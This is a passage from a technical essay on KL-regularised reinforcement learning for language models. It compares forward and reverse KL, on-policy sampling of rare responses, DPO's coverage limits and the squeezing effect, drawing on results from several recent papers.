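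Forward KL also reduces preference collapse. If the reference model finds two responses equally probable and 60% of people prefer one of them, the optimum at β = 0.1 splits probability between them 89:11 under forward KL and 98:2 under reverse KL. At β = 0.01, the split is about 99:1 under forward KL, while the minority response's share under reverse KL is less than 10⁻¹⁷. Neither penalty evens out the probabilities of equally rewarded responses. Equal rewards give equal denominators, so A remains ten times as probable as B in every column of the table.

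Forward KL doesn't constrain the tail closely either, because it weights each response by its reference probability. Making a one-in-a-million response a million times rarer adds only about 0.000013 to the divergence. In the table, suppressing D as strongly as the reverse-KL optimum does would lower the forward-KL objective by only 0.0006.

### A target that the model cannot represent

The direction of the distance to the target matters most when no setting of the model's parameters reproduces the target. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, analyses this for RLVR with pass/fail rewards. The target there is the *filtered model*, the reference model restricted to responses that pass, which the tilted distribution approaches as β goes to zero. (Dymetman uses the base model as the reference.)

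The reverse KL from the policy to the filtered model is infinite for every language model, because a language model gives every failing response some probability and the filtered model gives it none. Training therefore cannot minimise it directly, so developers use a small positive β to approximate the filtered model. The forward KL from the filtered model to the policy is finite and can serve as an objective.

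In theory, β need not be tiny. If the reference model passes with probability p and developers want a pass rate of μ, the tilted distribution achieves it at

β = 1 / (ln[μ/(1 − μ)] + ln[(1 − p)/p])

A 90% pass rate requires β ≈ 0.23 if the reference model passes 10% of the time and β ≈ 0.45 if it passes half the time. Values of 0.01 or 0.001 are far lower than either.

Dymetman argues that small values of β become harmful when the model family is *misspecified*, meaning that it does not contain the target. A policy's score is its pass rate minus β times its KL divergence from the reference, so for a small enough β, even a slight advantage in pass rate outweighs any loss of variety. This is harmless if the model can reach the filtered model, which has a perfect pass rate. Otherwise, the policy with the highest attainable pass rate may be one that has memorised a few valid answers, which is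 easy for a language model to do.

A toy example makes the argument concrete. Dymetman considers sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and counts a sequence as valid if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 sequences are valid, and the base model produces one of them about 35% of the time. The policy is a bigram model, which chooses each token by looking only at the token before it. After a middle token of 2, it cannot know whether the sequence began with 0 or 1, so it cannot reproduce the filtered model. Dymetman computed all the gradients exactly, with no sampling noise, and trained the policy at several values of β:

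| β | Entropy (nats) | Most probable sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 at 37%, the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 at 63%, 111 at 20%, 222 at 14% |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 at 97% |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 at 99.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 at 99.6% |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0 and gives nearly half its probability to the six valid sequences other than 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.2, samples from the ideal tilted distribution would pass almost 99% of the time and still include all nine valid sequences in their base proportions, but the trained policy gives very little probability to six of them.

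Dymetman also fitted the same bigram family to the filtered model with forward KL. The best fit had a forward KL of 1.02 from the filtered model, against about 6.3 for the reward-trained policy at small β. But it produced valid sequences only 39% of the time, barely more often than the base model. When the family cannot represent the target, a model that covers all the valid sequences also produces many invalid ones. The same happened with eight random base models, where the forward-KL fits averaged 43% validity and policies trained at β = 0.02 averaged 99.6%.

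The final collapse onto 000 is a failure of optimization, not a result of misspecification. A bigram policy can always begin with 0, choose the middle token in the base model's proportions and always end with 0. This policy always produces valid sequences and is closer to the base model than one that only produces 000, so it scores higher at every positive β, but gradient ascent did not find it. Dymetman observed a similar failure with a more flexible policy that could represent the filtered model exactly. At small β, the strong push towards validity drove the policy onto very few sequences before it could approach the right distribution. Starting from a solution trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse.

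It is unclear how badly misspecified real language models are. A transformer can look back at the first token, so it would handle this toy rule easily. Dymetman cites proofs that some simple checkers define filtered models that no standard language model can match, but the proofs show only that such cases exist.

### Reverse KL in name, forward KL in gradient

The formula in a paper may also differ from what the training code optimises, which complicates experiments on the direction of KL. Summing over all possible responses is infeasible, so the code estimates the KL from sampled tokens. GRPO uses an estimator called k3, which equals w − 1 − log w for a sampled token with ratio w = π_ref/π. The average of k3 is the reverse KL, but GRPO puts k3 in the loss and differentiates it token by token. Zhang and Ba (2026) show in *EMA Policy Gradient* that the average gradient is then that of the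 forward KL between the two next-token distributions. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude in *A Comedy of Estimators* that GRPO's penalty does not optimise the intended reverse-KL objective for whole responses.

A forward-KL gradient of this kind still does little to restore responses that the policy has stopped producing. Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 10% and the policy gives it one in a million. The correction is 100,000 times the usual size, but it is applied only about once in a million draws. If the token begins a different line of reasoning, the policy also almost never reaches the contexts that follow it, so the penalty has almost no effect there.

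Classic RLHF usually subtracts the KL estimate from the reward instead. Shah and colleagues tested four combinations of estimator and placement while training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics. Only the plain log-ratio in the reward gives the correct reverse-KL gradient. Training with it was stable and produced models that did better on mathematics and on science questions outside the training domain. Evidence against "reverse KL" from GRPO-style experiments therefore does not apply directly to RLHF.

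### Experiments that swap the divergence

In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter theorem prover on about 10,000 problems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They kept the filtered model as the target throughout and used a parameter to move the divergence from forward KL towards reverse KL. They then measured pass@1 and pass@256 on 200 held-out problems.

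Their method matched the pass@1 of standard reinforcement learning when its divergence was close to reverse KL. When the divergence was close to forward KL, the method had the best pass@256 of all those they compared and improved pass@1 over the starting model, though by less than it did near reverse KL. GRPO without a penalty was well ahead of the starting model at pass@1 but behind it by pass@16. On one problem, all 16 of GRPO's sampled proofs were identical.

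This fits the view that reverse KL is precise but narrow. Yet GRPO with its ordinary penalty at β = 0.1 also preserved coverage. Like the near-forward version, it left only three problems unsolvable within the sampling budget, but it improved fewer problems than unpenalised GRPO. A heavier penalty provided much of the protection that Kruszewski and colleagues sought from a different divergence. They do not settle whether the divergences have different optima within the model family or only lead training along different paths.

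Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, applied a penalty only to problems that the reference model nearly always solved. They identified these problems before training by sampling eight answers to each problem from the reference model. The penalty discouraged the policy from making the reference model's correct answers less likely. They compared this method with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty, and with a version of DAPO that applies GRPO's usual reverse-KL penalty to every problem.

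They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries on the BIRD benchmark, then tested it on BIRD, on a second query benchmark called Spider and on six sets of mathematics problems. The first column shows results for a single attempt, in which the model picks the most probable token at every step. The mathematics column shows average pass@k, with k between 8 and 64.

| Penalty | BIRD, one attempt | BIRD, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
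|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| None (DAPO) | 60.0 | 69.0 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Reverse KL, all problems | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Mixed, nearer reverse | 60.1 | 69.1 | 80.1 | 57.9 |
| Mixed, nearer forward | 60.5 | 70.4 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric and compares each distribution with the average of the two. On BIRD itself, forward and reverse KL perform almost equally well, and every trained model has a lower pass@16 than the original model. Forward KL is clearly better only on the other two kinds of test.

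Part of that advantage comes from the set-up, because the forward-KL run differed from the reverse-KL run in more than direction. It applied its penalty only to problems the model had already mastered, and it rehearsed stored correct answers. The runs with the two mixed divergences split the problems the same way, which makes them a fairer comparison. On mathematics, the mixture nearer reverse KL closes about three quarters of the gap between the reverse-KL and forward-KL runs, so most of the benefit there probably comes from the split and the stored answers. But on Spider, scores rise steadily as the divergence approaches forward KL, so direction seems to matter there.

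Training on mathematics gave a similar ranking. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average pass@k rose from 65.4 to 68.0 with reverse KL and to 70.4 with forward KL. For Llama, it fell from 55.1 to 49.6 with reverse KL and to 54.4 with forward KL.

Li and colleagues also found the trade-off expected from the forward-KL optimum. When they applied the Jensen–Shannon penalty to the entire dataset, pass@16 on BIRD rose to 76.6, above the original model, but single-attempt accuracy fell to 57.4, below GRPO without a penalty. Their reverse-KL run used a weight of 0.01 because weights above 0.02 hindered learning. Kruszewski and colleagues used a weight ten times larger, which may explain why the reverse-KL penalty preserved coverage in their experiment but did much worse in Li and colleagues' experiment.

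Smaller comparisons have had mixed results. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), reverse KL beat forward KL on mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, probably because forward KL kept the entropy higher than was useful. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), forward KL did clearly better. That paper compared the policy with a rough proxy built from the current policy, rather than with a trusted starting model. Reverse KL forced the policy to imitate the proxy's flaws, while forward KL mainly stopped it from discarding plausible tokens. The better direction therefore depends partly on whether the policy should imitate the distribution it is compared with.

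### Measuring both directions in one run

In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured forward and reverse KL during the same RLVR training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until its score on AIME24, a set of competition problems, was about to decline. They then used that checkpoint as the reference model and continued training with β between 0.001 and 1. Values up to 0.1 only delayed the decline. At β = 1, the score stayed stable but stopped improving. After 100 steps, reverse KL from the reference was much lower at larger values of β, but forward KL fell much more slowly as β increased. They attribute this difference to reverse KL being mode-seeking.

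The exact optimum behaves differently. In the four-response example, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the reverse KL of the optimal policy from 0.56 to 0.10, but the forward KL falls faster, from 1.66 to 0.12. The gap in the ARMOR runs must therefore come from the training process, not from the optimum of the written objective. The main ARMOR runs also used the k3 estimator, which has a forward-KL gradient for each token. An estimator with a reverse-KL gradient led to the same choice between decline and stagnation.

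A more likely cause is that the policy learns only from its own samples, which rarely include the solutions it is losing. Huang, Wu and colleagues propose a remedy that fits this explanation. They add one correct response from the reference model to every group of training samples, which helped prevent the decline without any KL penalty.

### When one strategy has a higher reward

Huang, Xu and Li (2026) argue in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that no fixed penalty can guarantee variety. They group responses into *strategies*, sets of responses whose probabilities rise and fall together under training updates. On mathematics problems, strategies roughly match recognisable solution methods. They prove that, with a KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty, the optimum gives nearly all the probability to the best strategy if its reward exceeds the runner-up's by a large enough multiple of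 β.

The forward-KL formula leads to the same conclusion, but the threshold is much higher. Suppose the best strategy has 20% of the reference probability and all the others have equal, lower rewards. The best strategy reaches 99% probability at a reward gap of about 6β under a reverse-KL penalty and about 80β under a forward-KL penalty. With β = 0.001 and success rates of 95% and 90%, the gap is 50β. Forward KL would then leave the other strategies with 1.6% of the probability, enough that a few hundred samples would likely include at least one of them, while reverse KL would leave them with less than 10⁻²¹.

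In Huang, Xu and Li's RLVR experiments, accuracy under GRPO eventually dropped abruptly, whether training used a KL penalty, a Jensen–Shannon penalty or no penalty. Li and colleagues got good results with Jensen–Shannon, but they compared models after four to eight passes through the data, whereas Huang, Xu and Li studied the collapse late in training. The two findings are compatible because a penalty can preserve variety during a run of ordinary length and still fail in a longer one.

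## Which responses on-policy reinforcement learning reaches

In on-policy training, a response affects the policy only as often as the policy samples it. A policy that starts at the reference model may therefore never match the tilted distribution in the tail, because its samples contain almost no information about the tail.

### The average update for each response

The simplest model of training treats each response as a separate item with its own adjustable score zᵢ. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities pᵢ, and no two responses share parameters. The average reward is r̄ = Σ pⱼrⱼ. Raising zᵢ slightly changes pᵢ at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and every other pⱼ at the rate −pᵢpⱼ. Multiplying these rates by the rewards and adding them up gives the gradient:

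∂r̄/∂zᵢ = pᵢrᵢ − pᵢ · Σ pⱼrⱼ = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

Each score therefore moves according to how far the response is above or below average, multiplied by how probable the response already is. In the four-response example, the average reward under the reference model is 0.7745:

| Response | Probability | Reward | Reward minus average | Push on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | +0.2255 | +0.1128 |
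| B | 0.05 | 1 | +0.2255 | +0.0113 |
| C | 0.449 | 0.5 | −0.2745 | −0.1233 |
| D | 0.001 | 0 | −0.7745 | −0.0008 |

D is by far the worst response, but training pushes against it about 160 times more weakly than against C, which is only mediocre.

Adding a KL penalty replaces rᵢ in this formula with rᵢ − β · log(pᵢ/π_ref(i)) but leaves the factor pᵢ in front. The pushes are all zero when the policy equals the tilted distribution. Otherwise, the factor pᵢ keeps the correction to a rare response weak, even if its probability is thousands of times too high or too low.

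The factor pᵢ also makes bad responses harder to suppress as they become rarer. Suppose there are only two responses, a good one and a bad one with a small probability p, and their rewards differ by Δ. Without a penalty, the average update gives dp/dt ≈ −2Δp², so 1/p grows at a constant rate. Each tenfold cut in p then takes ten times as much training as the one before. At β = 0.1, the optimal probability of D is about one in 12 million. On this schedule, reducing its probability from one in 1,000 to that level would take about 1,350 times as much training as reducing it to one in 10,000. Practical optimisers rescale gradients, so real schedules differ, but the gradient still shrinks with p.

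### Equally good answers drift apart

A and B have the same reward, but A gets ten times the push because it is ten times as probable. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proves that, when training maximises expected reward with no KL penalty, the log of the odds between two responses changes at the rate

pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄) − pⱼ(rⱼ − r̄)

If responses i and j are equally good and better than average, the more probable one gains more probability, so it starts the next update with a larger lead.

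The drift has no limit in this model. The unnormalised weight of a response is w = exp(z). For two responses with equal rewards, 1/w changes at the same rate, so the difference between 1/w for B and 1/w for A stays constant. If the weights start at the reference probabilities, that difference is 20 − 2 = 18. B's weight can therefore never exceed 1/18 (about 0.056), while A's can grow indefinitely. By the time A's weight has grown tenfold, the odds of A over B have risen from 10:1 to 91:1. The objective does not favour either response, so the collapse comes entirely from the path that training takes.

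The paper calls this collapse inevitable even when rewards are equal, which is too strong. If every response had the same reward, rᵢ − r̄ would always be zero and the average update would change nothing. The gap in probability between A and B widens only while the model still produces worse responses, and it widens more slowly as those become rare.

A small grid experiment shows the effect. Two end points had the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and only 7 to the other. GRPO found both early in training but still ended up at the 35-path end point nearly 100% of the time, despite an entropy bonus meant to encourage variety. The paper's language-model experiments used tasks with many valid answers, such as listing all the causal graphs that fit some data. Models trained with GRPO recovered 16%, 32% and 10% of the valid answers on three tasks. Dividing rewards by outcome frequency, the paper's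 remedy, raised these figures to 44%, 90% and 61%. All these language-model runs included a KL penalty, so they do not directly test the theorem, which assumes no penalty, but they suggest that an ordinary penalty can be too weak to preserve variety.

The same feedback could explain why GX-Chen and colleagues' model usually ended up writing only 1, even though 1 and 2 earned equal rewards. The base model already favoured 1, so the larger updates for 1 could have moved the model away from the optimum.

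### Rare responses seldom appear in training

The gradient formula is an average over infinitely many samples, but a training run draws only a limited number. By the pass@k formula, a response with a probability of 10⁻⁶ has about a 9.5% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples. Reaching a 50% chance takes about 693,000 samples.

A response gets a full-sized update if it is sampled, but otherwise training provides no direct information about it. Let zᵢ be the score of response i and pᵢ its probability. A sampled response y with reward r(y) changes zᵢ in proportion to (r(y) − b)(1 − pᵢ) if y is response i, and to −(r(y) − b)pᵢ if it is not, where b is a baseline such as the batch's average reward. If b is that average, the changes to any unsampled response's score add up to zero over the batch. Its probability still changes when the softmax renormalises, but by the same factor as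 that of every other unsampled response.

In this model, unsampled responses therefore keep their relative probabilities. In the earlier example, insults outnumber dangerous instructions nine to one. If neither kind appears in the samples, training leaves that ratio unchanged, even if the reward model scores dangerous instructions much lower. The KL penalty does not help, because a response outside the batch adds nothing to the sampled estimate of the KL, however much its probability has changed.

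In *F-GRPO*, Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) ran RLVR on 39,202 mathematics problems, with eight samples per problem in each of up to ten passes. That is at most 80 samples per problem and about 3.1 million in total. A solution with a probability of one in 1,000 would have about an 8% chance of appearing at least once in 80 samples. A type of mistake that occurred once in a million responses on every problem would come up about three times in the whole run. Training is therefore more likely to sample a rare kind of behaviour that recurs across prompts than a rare response to one prompt.

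Larger groups of samples do not always protect rare solutions. In GRPO, a group in which all responses are correct, or all are wrong, produces no update. What threatens a rare correct solution is a group with mixed results that does not contain it, because the update then favours its more common rivals. If a model solves a problem with probability μ, and the rare solution has probability τ, Plyusov and colleagues show that the chance of such a group of N samples is

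(1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ

The first term is the chance of missing the rare solution. The other two remove the groups in which every response is correct or every response is wrong. The second column below applies the formula to μ = 50% and τ = 1%. The other columns show results for Qwen2.5-7B, trained with no KL penalty:

| Samples per problem | Chance of updating without the rare solution | pass@1 | pass@256 | Fall in log-probability of rare solutions, per token |
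|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 36.2 | 75.0 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 84% | 36.4 | 71.1 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 92% | 37.3 | 64.1 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 85% | 38.4 | 67.5 | 0.66 |
| 32 | 72% | 39.2 | 70.1 | 0.52 |

Before training, the model scored 10.9 at pass@1 and 70.5 at pass@256. Pass@256 fell most with groups of eight, a common choice. The close match with the second column is partly luck, since real problems have many values of μ and τ, and the peak moves to larger groups when the solution is rarer. But Plyusov and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a simulation with 128,000 separate responses, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of correct responses rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes that probability became concentrated on a small subset of them. Only groups of 131,072 preserved nearly all the correct responses.

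### Shared weights move unsampled responses

The last column of the table contradicts the model of separate responses. For that column, Plyusov and colleagues drew 800 responses from the base model for each of 256 training problems, kept the correct ones and selected the 1% with the lowest probability per token. After training with groups of eight, the log-probability of these 1,263 solutions had fallen by an average of 0.68 per token, which makes each token about half as probable. At that rate, a 300-token solution becomes less probable by a factor of more than 10⁸⁸. Renormalisation could cause this only if the sampled responses ended up with all but 10⁻⁸⁸ of the total probability.

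One reason is that language models build responses token by token, so if training makes an opening less likely, every response that starts that way becomes less likely too, even if it was never sampled. More importantly, the same network weights produce the probabilities for all prompts and responses. An update that makes one insult less likely can do the same to similar insults, and to good responses that resemble it in some irrelevant way. Training made the solutions in the table far less likely even though they were correct.

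These effects also carry over from one prompt to another. Plyusov and colleagues trained a small transformer on mazes that each had only one accepted route. Early in training, GRPO often reduced pass@k at large k on mazes outside the training set. These drops could not have come from probability moving to another correct route.

Random rewards test more cleanly how far updates spread, because they contain no information about which responses are good. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained versions of OLMo 3, an open model, with rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1. They tracked the log-probabilities of responses saved from the model before training. With 10,000 prompts covering mathematics, code and instruction following, the log-probabilities fell about as much on prompts outside the training set as on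 those in it. With 100 mathematics prompts, the damage was mostly confined to mathematics. Accuracy on GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, fell from 86% to about 32%, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell only from about 65% to 62%.

Training can therefore change responses far outside its samples, and the choice of prompts affects how far the change spreads. But none of these experiments measured whether making common bad responses less likely also makes rare, worse ones less likely.

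### Sampling bad outputs on purpose

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, compared ordinary training with a method that does not wait for bad outputs to appear by chance. Their method, RePULSe, trains a second language model, q, to produce low-reward responses to the same prompts. Each round of training works as follows:

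1. Define a target σ(y) proportional to π(y) · exp(−γ · r(y)). This is the policy's current distribution tilted towards low reward, with γ setting the strength of the tilt.
2. Sample responses from q, and give each one a weight proportional to σ(y)/q(y), so that together they approximate samples from σ.
3. Use these responses to train q to imitate σ more closely.
4. Update the policy with ordinary reinforcement learning on its own samples, and add a term that lowers the log-probability of the weighted bad responses.

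q's target changes with the policy, so q keeps searching for bad responses that are still relatively probable. Zhao and colleagues train q with a forward KL so that it covers many kinds of bad output. In the main comparisons, they gave RePULSe half as many policy updates as ordinary training because it needs about twice as many samples per update.

Zhao and colleagues first ran a test small enough that they could compute the probability in the tail exactly, without sampling. DistilGPT2, a small language model, completed the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and a toxicity classifier supplied the reward. They counted an output as bad if it contained any of 19 listed tokens, mostly swear words. To find the total probability of bad outputs, they added the probability of a bad first token to the probability that each of the roughly 50,000 other first tokens would occur and be followed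 by a bad second token.

Ordinary reinforcement learning, using either RLOO or PPO (a standard algorithm for RLHF), cut the probability of bad outputs quickly at first and then made little further progress. This early plateau is expected because each batch contained 500 responses, so once the probability of a bad output falls to one in 10,000, only about 5% of batches contain one. RePULSe kept reducing the probability and finished much lower, with almost the same average reward. Models with similar average rewards can therefore differ greatly in how often they produce rare bad outputs.

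These runs had no KL penalty. Weak KL penalties made little difference, but a strong one created a trade-off, because making bad outputs less likely than they are at the optimum must lower the reward or move the model further from the reference model. RePULSe achieved a better trade-off than ordinary training with an extra penalty on low rewards.

Two larger tests used a learned preference reward, a KL penalty and 20,000 prompts, some of them designed to provoke harmful answers. SmolLM-135M-Instruct wrote responses of up to 20 tokens in one test, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote up to 100 in the other. An output counted as bad if its reward fell below a threshold that Zhao and colleagues chose after reading examples. RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average return and bad outputs in both tests, though with SmolLM only at low rates of bad output. It also seemed to make the models harder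 to attack with optimised nonsense suffixes, but that comparison covered only ten prompts.

The tests were too small to measure the one-in-a-million failures that motivated the method. Each SmolLM run was scored on 50,000 held-out samples and each Llama run on 10,000. The same reward model was used to train the policy and to identify bad outputs, so both training and evaluation would have missed any harmful output that it scored too highly. Zhao and colleagues used fairly strong KL penalties so that training would nearly converge on a limited budget. With weaker penalties, RePULSe did better than ordinary training given the same number of updates but much worse than ordinary training given twice as many. Zhao and colleagues also expect q to have more difficulty with a better-trained starting model, which would produce few bad outputs for q to learn from.

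One preliminary result with SmolLM supports generalisation from common bad outputs to rare ones. Zhao and colleagues subtracted a fixed penalty from every reward below a threshold. A penalty that also covered milder bad outputs reduced the worst ones more than a penalty on the worst ones alone. They suspect that generalisation explains this, since the milder outputs appear more often and provide more training signal. Results from RePULSe suggest that such generalisation still leaves some bad outputs that direct sampling can reduce further.

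### How much prior probability a behaviour needs

Training has the same difficulty in promoting a rare good response as in suppressing a rare bad one. Clay and colleagues measured this in an RLVR task in which a model had to produce a particular film quotation. A pass/fail reward required the exact words, while a graded reward gave partial credit according to how few edits would turn the output into the quotation. They repeated the comparison on a competition mathematics problem, with partial credit for five steps of a correct solution. The table shows success rates for models that had no extra training on the target beforehand:

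| Task and model | Before | After, pass/fail reward | After, graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation, Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Quotation, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Quotation, Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Quotation, Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.92% | 10.2% | 92.2% |

Training with the pass/fail reward taught the quotation when the starting rate was about 3.5%, but not when it was about 0.5%. Fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B on the quotation beforehand raised its starting rate to 14%, and the same pass/fail training then raised the rate to 98.7%. The model was therefore probably not too small to learn the task.

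The boundary between 0.5% and 3.5% does not apply to every task. On the mathematics problem, a model that started at 3.92% reached only 10.2% with the pass/fail reward. Clay and colleagues say that Qwen3-1.7B "failed entirely" on the quotation, but its success rate rose twentyfold, so it may have needed more training. In the two-response model, the time before a rare good response's probability starts rising quickly is inversely proportional to its starting value. Qwen2-7B took about 40 steps to start improving, so a model with a starting rate of 0.48% would take about 290.

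Graded rewards help because partial successes are more common than complete ones. Rewarding outputs that contain half of the quotation makes them more frequent, and some of them will contain a little more. Clay and colleagues conclude that dense rewards can teach behaviour with negligible support in the base model. In their successful cases, however, "negligible" means about 0.5% to 4%, high enough for the complete behaviour to appear in a few hundred samples. Qwen3-8B never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples before training, and the graded reward did not help it either. The mathematics reward also relied on a worked solution to one known problem, and developers will seldom have such a solution for the behaviour they want to teach.

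Clay and colleagues first trained the mathematics model to avoid the correct solution, then trained it with the graded reward. The average reward rose to about 0.6, the most a wrong answer could earn, but the model never gave the right answer in 128 test samples.

RLHF may reach responses that the reference model would almost never produce, because preference reward models give graded scores. This can happen only if the score rises along the way from common responses to these rare ones, and each intermediate kind of response is common enough to appear in the samples.

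## What DPO constrains and what it leaves free

On-policy training has little effect on responses that the policy rarely samples. DPO trains on whatever responses its dataset contains, so it can change the probability of responses that the policy would almost never produce. But each comparison constrains only the relative probability of two responses, and the DPO loss doesn't determine how the remaining probability is distributed among other responses.

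### The loss depends on a single gap

DPO uses the formula for the tilted distribution π* in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives

r(y) = β · log [π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β · log Z

Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, retrace the remaining steps. DPO puts the policy in training, π, in the place of π* and inserts the resulting reward into the Bradley–Terry model. That model uses only the difference between two rewards, so β · log Z cancels. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss is

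L = −log σ(β · h), where h = log [π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺)] − log [π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻)]

and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Without Z, which is a sum over every possible response, the loss is cheap to compute. But the policy enters it only through the gap h. Multiplying the probabilities of both responses by the same factor changes neither h nor the loss.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and annotators have compared only two of them:

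| | Preferred | Rejected | Unseen | DPO loss, β = 0.1 | Reverse KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Policy 1 | 0.7 | 0.007 | 0.293 | 0.489 | 0.48 |
| Policy 2 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9899 | 0.489 | 1.55 |

Both policies make the preferred response 100 times as probable as the rejected one, so h = ln 100 ≈ 4.6 and the losses are equal. Yet Policy 2 gives 99% of its probability to a response that nobody has judged. The RLHF objective would differ between the two policies, because it includes a reward for the unseen response and a penalty for the larger KL.

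Collecting more votes on the same pair would not determine the third response's probability. If 61% of annotators chose the preferred response, a gap of 4.6 would be exactly optimal at β = 0.1, and both policies would minimise the loss. If all of them chose it, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, so no finite gap would be optimal. Only comparisons that include the third response can determine its probability. When comparisons link all n responses to a prompt, they fix n − 1 gaps, and the requirement that probabilities sum to one fixes the rest, which gives the tilted distribution. Preference datasets often contain a single pair per prompt, so nearly every possible response, like the third one here, appears in no comparison.

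### How much coverage DPO needs

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) generalize this example into a result about coverage. They treat the log-ratio in the DPO loss as an implicit reward and assume that its mean squared error is at most ε over responses sampled from the reference model. This assumption is generous, since preference data reveal only differences between rewards. They prove that a DPO policy can satisfy it and still have an RLHF objective of minus infinity.

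The proof also uses three responses, but the reference model gives the third a probability of zero. The policy gives the other two slightly too little probability and puts the remainder on the third, which makes the reverse KL infinite. The average error leaves out the third response because the reference model never samples it. In a real language model, every string has a positive probability, so the reverse KL would be large but finite. For example, moving half of the policy's probability to a string with a reference probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ would add about 46 to the reverse KL.

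Song and colleagues also prove that DPO works under *global coverage*, which means that, for some constant C, no policy the model could represent gives any response more than C times its reference probability. DPO's shortfall from the best achievable objective is then at most of order C√ε. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, at least one 100-token string must have a reference probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰ or less. If the policy could put all its probability on any string, C would be at least about 10⁴⁷⁰, which makes the bound too loose to be useful for language models.

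On-policy RLHF needs a weaker coverage condition. Song and colleagues assume that training finds the exact optimum for the learned reward, and that this reward always lies between −R and R, which developers can ensure by clipping it. The trained model's reverse KL from the reference model is then at most 2R/β, so coverage only has to hold for policies within that distance. The shortfall has the same form as before, with a smaller constant.

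Under the same assumptions, the tilted distribution gives a more concrete limit. No response can become more than exp(2R/β) times as probable as it was before fine-tuning. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 500 million, so a string that started at 10⁻⁴⁰ stays below 10⁻³¹. At β = 0.01 the factor is nearly 10⁸⁷, and the limit rules out very little. Song and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their bound, whose constant can grow exponentially with the KL divergence. The limit also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, which is a strong assumption because responses in the tail are rarely sampled and errors in their probabilities are rarely corrected.

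DPO has no separate reward to clip, because its implicit reward is the log-ratio. An error on one rare response can therefore distort the whole distribution. Suppose a response has a reference probability of 1 in 10,000 and its implicit reward is 10 too high, while the implicit rewards of all other responses are correct. The mean squared error is only 0.01. At β = 0.1, however, the error multiplies that response's weight by e¹⁰⁰, and the forward KL from the reference model exceeds 90. DPO therefore does not control KL in either direction outside its data.

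### The squeezing effect

The training process, not the loss, determines where the remaining probability goes. Each DPO step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. Lowering the probability of a rejected response that is already unlikely has an odd side effect.

Take the simple model from the previous section, with a separate score for each response. A small gradient step of size η that pushes down response k reduces its score by η(1 − pₖ) and raises the score of every other response j by ηpⱼ. After renormalisation, the change for each of the others is

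Δ log pⱼ ≈ η · (pⱼ + pₖ − S), where S = Σ pᵢ²

S is the chance that two independent samples are the same response, so it is high when the distribution is concentrated. If pₖ is close to zero, only responses with a probability above S gain. In a sharply peaked distribution, that may be the top response alone:

| Response | Probability | Change when training pushes down E | Change when training pushes down A |
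|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | +0.18 | −0.22 |
| B | 0.200 | −0.22 | +0.38 |
| C | 0.150 | −0.27 | +0.33 |
| D | 0.049 | −0.37 | +0.22 |
| E | 0.001 | −1.42 | +0.18 |

The changes are in log-probability, in units of η. Pushing down the rare response E also lowers B, C and D, and A gains all the probability the others lose. Pushing down A, the most common response, raises all the others.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the *squeezing effect*. For a single softmax prediction, they prove that the rejected option always loses probability and the most likely alternative always gains it. They describe the other patterns as trends. Likely options tend to gain probability, unlikely ones tend to lose it, and the effect tends to be stronger when the distribution is more peaked or the rejected option is less likely. A language model makes such a prediction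 at every token, and DPO also raises the probability of the preferred response, so the effect on whole responses is more complicated.

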